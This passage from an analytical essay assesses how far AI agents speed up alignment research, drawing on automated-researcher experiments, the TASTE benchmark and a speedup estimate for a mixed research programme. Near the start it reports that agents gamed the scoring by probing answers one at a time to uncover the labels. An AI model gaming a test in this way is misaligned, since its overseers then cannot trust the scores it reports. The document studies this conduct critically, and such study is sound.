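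People still chose the problem and built the scoring. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the team deliberately picked a question with a single objective score. The agents' best method also did well on mathematics (0.94) and less well on code (0.47), while the second-best method made results on code worse. When the team used Anthropic's production training system to try one method on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. That method had previously scored 0.78.

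The agents also tried to cheat. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected. Even agents that didn't cheat had many chances to tune their methods to the test data, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

### Better choices or more attempts

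The comparison with the two researchers doesn't show how much the agents gained from better choices. At eight hours a day, the researchers worked 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

A comparison between two teams of nine agents is more informative. People gave each agent on one team a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents on the other team chose their own directions and soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic, the second team still reached almost three times the human score of 0.23, or a little under 0.69, so most of the improvement needed no human direction. Assigning directions added roughly another 0.3 with the same number of agents. That counts as a gain from better selection, although people supplied the directions.

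The directions may have helped simply by spreading the agents out, for the same reason that the ten highest-scoring experiments make a poor batch. Wen and colleagues consider it debatable whether solving such problems takes taste or just diversity. Responding to results also mattered. The agents made much less progress when the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

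Later work covers more safety problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved the model's scores on several public benchmarks without making it much less capable. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For every failure, the model trained with the top method also outscored the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

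Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and they contributed only about four ideas per failure, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts.

That difference in numbers could explain the result by itself. Suppose the agents' ideas were no better than the researchers', so that each of the 154 ideas for a failure was equally likely to be the best. The agents would win on any one failure with probability 150/154, or 97%, and on all seven with probability $(150/154)^7$, or about 83%. Chen and colleagues warn that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upward. They suggest having agents supply many promising methods and people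 refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

This time, the 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 that didn't. All the agents began by reading the same literature survey, which may have given them enough starting points without one. In single test runs on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%, and removing the forum where agents read one another's results cut it from 23% to 17%. Sharing results therefore made the improvement about 1.4 times as large, compared with 2.2 times in the Parameter Golf contest.

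Chen and colleagues also had more success near production scale. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. The 65% score may be inflated because Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 solutions.

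### Judging safety proposals

When there is no objective way to score answers to a question, expert opinion is often the only standard available. TASTE, a benchmark by Baig and colleagues, tests whether a model can identify which of two safety research proposals is preferred by experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test hasn't covered. Four researchers, from a group of ten with six months to four years of experience, scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

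Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterward, the figure was 49%. It was clearly higher, at 68%, only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept those preferences, dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than two points, and let each proposal appear in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

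To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose preference set the answer. These scores agreed with the answer 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where the same person had scored both proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answer 60% of the time, and the worst models did no better than chance. Each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The experts' figure would have a margin of about nine points if the pairs were independent, but they aren't, because some proposals appear in more than one pair. The experts are probably better than Fable 5 on this test, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than the measured 17 points.

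Part of the gap seems easy to fix. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 whose proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

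When the team announced the benchmark, readers objected to the human baseline because the researchers could discuss the proposals and change their minds, while the models couldn't. They also pointed out that the researchers agreed more often than chance only after this discussion. The team accepted both points but replied that letting a model reason for longer is a more principled comparison than staging a discussion between copies of it. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. But the team acknowledged that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

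Another reader objected that neither side had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models had no web search. A real team would think for much longer before committing several months to a project.

The filtering also matters for estimates of research speed, because the 77% describes clear cases. On ordinary pairs, the experts agreed about half the time. If their choices among ordinary proposals are close to random, a much better judge could save a great deal of work, but we could not identify that judge by measuring agreement with experts. Baig and colleagues traced the disagreement in 23% of cases to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, which an experiment could sometimes settle.

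Models do better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't settle. One of them measures how closely a model's ratings of arguments match an expert's. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and the best scores have risen steadily since late 2024. Yet Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE. Judging research plans may be a different skill from judging arguments, or TASTE may be too small to detect it.

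### An estimate for a mixed programme

Suppose a safety programme spends half its time on scored questions and half on unscored ones. The calculation below applies Amdahl's law to each half, as in the estimate for AI research.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored questions: gain over experts | 1.15 | 2.3 | 4.37 |
| Scored questions: share that selection can shorten | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
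| Scored questions: speedup | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Unscored questions: gain over experts | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Unscored questions: share that selection can shorten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscored questions: speedup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Whole programme: speedup | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The gains for scored questions are TasteVal's result for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two ends of its interval. They include no deduction because these questions have a score. The weak-to-strong experiment can't give a better figure because its result combines the effect of choosing better experiments with the effect of running more of them.

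For unscored questions, TASTE suggests that current models would choose slightly worse than experts. If one proposal in five is good, and agreeing with the experts' labels means being right, choosing between two proposals with 60% accuracy yields a good one 23% of the time, compared with 29% at 77% accuracy. A programme would therefore keep its experts' choices, so its gain would be 1, meaning no improvement. The high case halves the top of TasteVal's interval, because hiding the score on that test roughly halved an earlier model's gain. The shares are judgments.

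In the middle case, a 24-month programme has 12 months of scored work and 12 months of unscored work. Better selection cuts the scored work to 7.3 months, so the programme takes 19.3 months. That assumes staff move to the unscored questions as soon as they finish the scored ones. If separate teams worked on the two halves at the same time, the programme would finish no sooner, because the unscored half would still take 12 months.

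Superhuman taste would speed up safety research much less than capabilities research if it worked only where there was a score. In a safety programme where half the work is scored, 14 times the best human's taste and a share of 0.9 would make that half run 6.1 times as fast, but the whole programme only 1.7 times as fast. Even instant answers to every scored question would at most double the programme's speed.

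Finding ways to score more questions raises that limit. If three quarters of the work had a score, the same superhuman taste would make the programme 2.7 times as fast. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), for example, turns part of the study of models' inner workings into a scored problem, with 20 tasks in which agents look for the internal features of a model that correspond to given concepts.

Designing such tests is hard to automate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that AI agents still rely heavily on people when creating benchmarks, particularly for ideas. A poor benchmark can also mislead the search. When Chen and colleagues gave their agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't generalize.

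### Safety research compared with capabilities research

If AI systems choose experiments well only where results can be scored, capabilities research will benefit more than safety research, because more of its results can be scored. The failures that Chen and colleagues studied show up in quick tests, but they think more serious ones may appear only when an agent works for days, and may take many long runs to observe reliably. They worry that this could also make safety improve more slowly than capability.

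The evidence for a widening gap is indirect. There seems to be no index of safety progress comparable to the one METR used to measure Anthropic's acceleration, so safety research could have sped up by less, the same amount or more. One sign of a gap is that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #194*), although TasteVal rated it about as good as the best experts or better on general AI research.

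People often reply that safety experiments cost less, so a fixed supply of computing power limits them less. The budgets of many projects support this. Baig and colleagues based their questions on 93 real proposals for four-month projects by one or two people, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. At the $150 an hour that Chen's team paid its researchers, one person working 160 hours a month would cost $24,000, which is more than the computing. By contrast, most researchers Forethought interviewed saw the time experiments take to run as the main limit on capabilities research.

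This reply supports the case for plentiful AI labour more than the case for better selection. A team that can test 150 ideas doesn't need to know in advance which one will work, just as a laboratory with 60 test chambers gains little from choosing its tests one at a time. Selection would matter more for the long, expensive experiments that Chen's team expects. For those, the team proposes training a model to predict which untested safety methods will work.

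*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* suggests that how much AI labour speeds up a project depends mostly on how conceptual or empirical the project is, and that safety research in general will probably gain more than the author's own, relatively conceptual work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes the assumption that more capable AI will make safety research proportionately more productive. Some forecasters rely on that assumption when they expect most safety work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

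Selection mistakes are also harder to correct in safety research. A capabilities team that backs a bad idea usually finds out from the next benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a safety team may find out only after releasing a dangerous model, and that AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the errors reviewers are least likely to notice.

Running more tests adds less protection than it seems to if the tests share a flaw. Suppose each of five tests has a 10% chance of missing a deceptive model. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000 if they fail independently, but could be as high as one in ten if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Good selection would then mean choosing a sixth test that doesn't depend on that assumption, even if another test like the first five would be quicker to run and easier to score.
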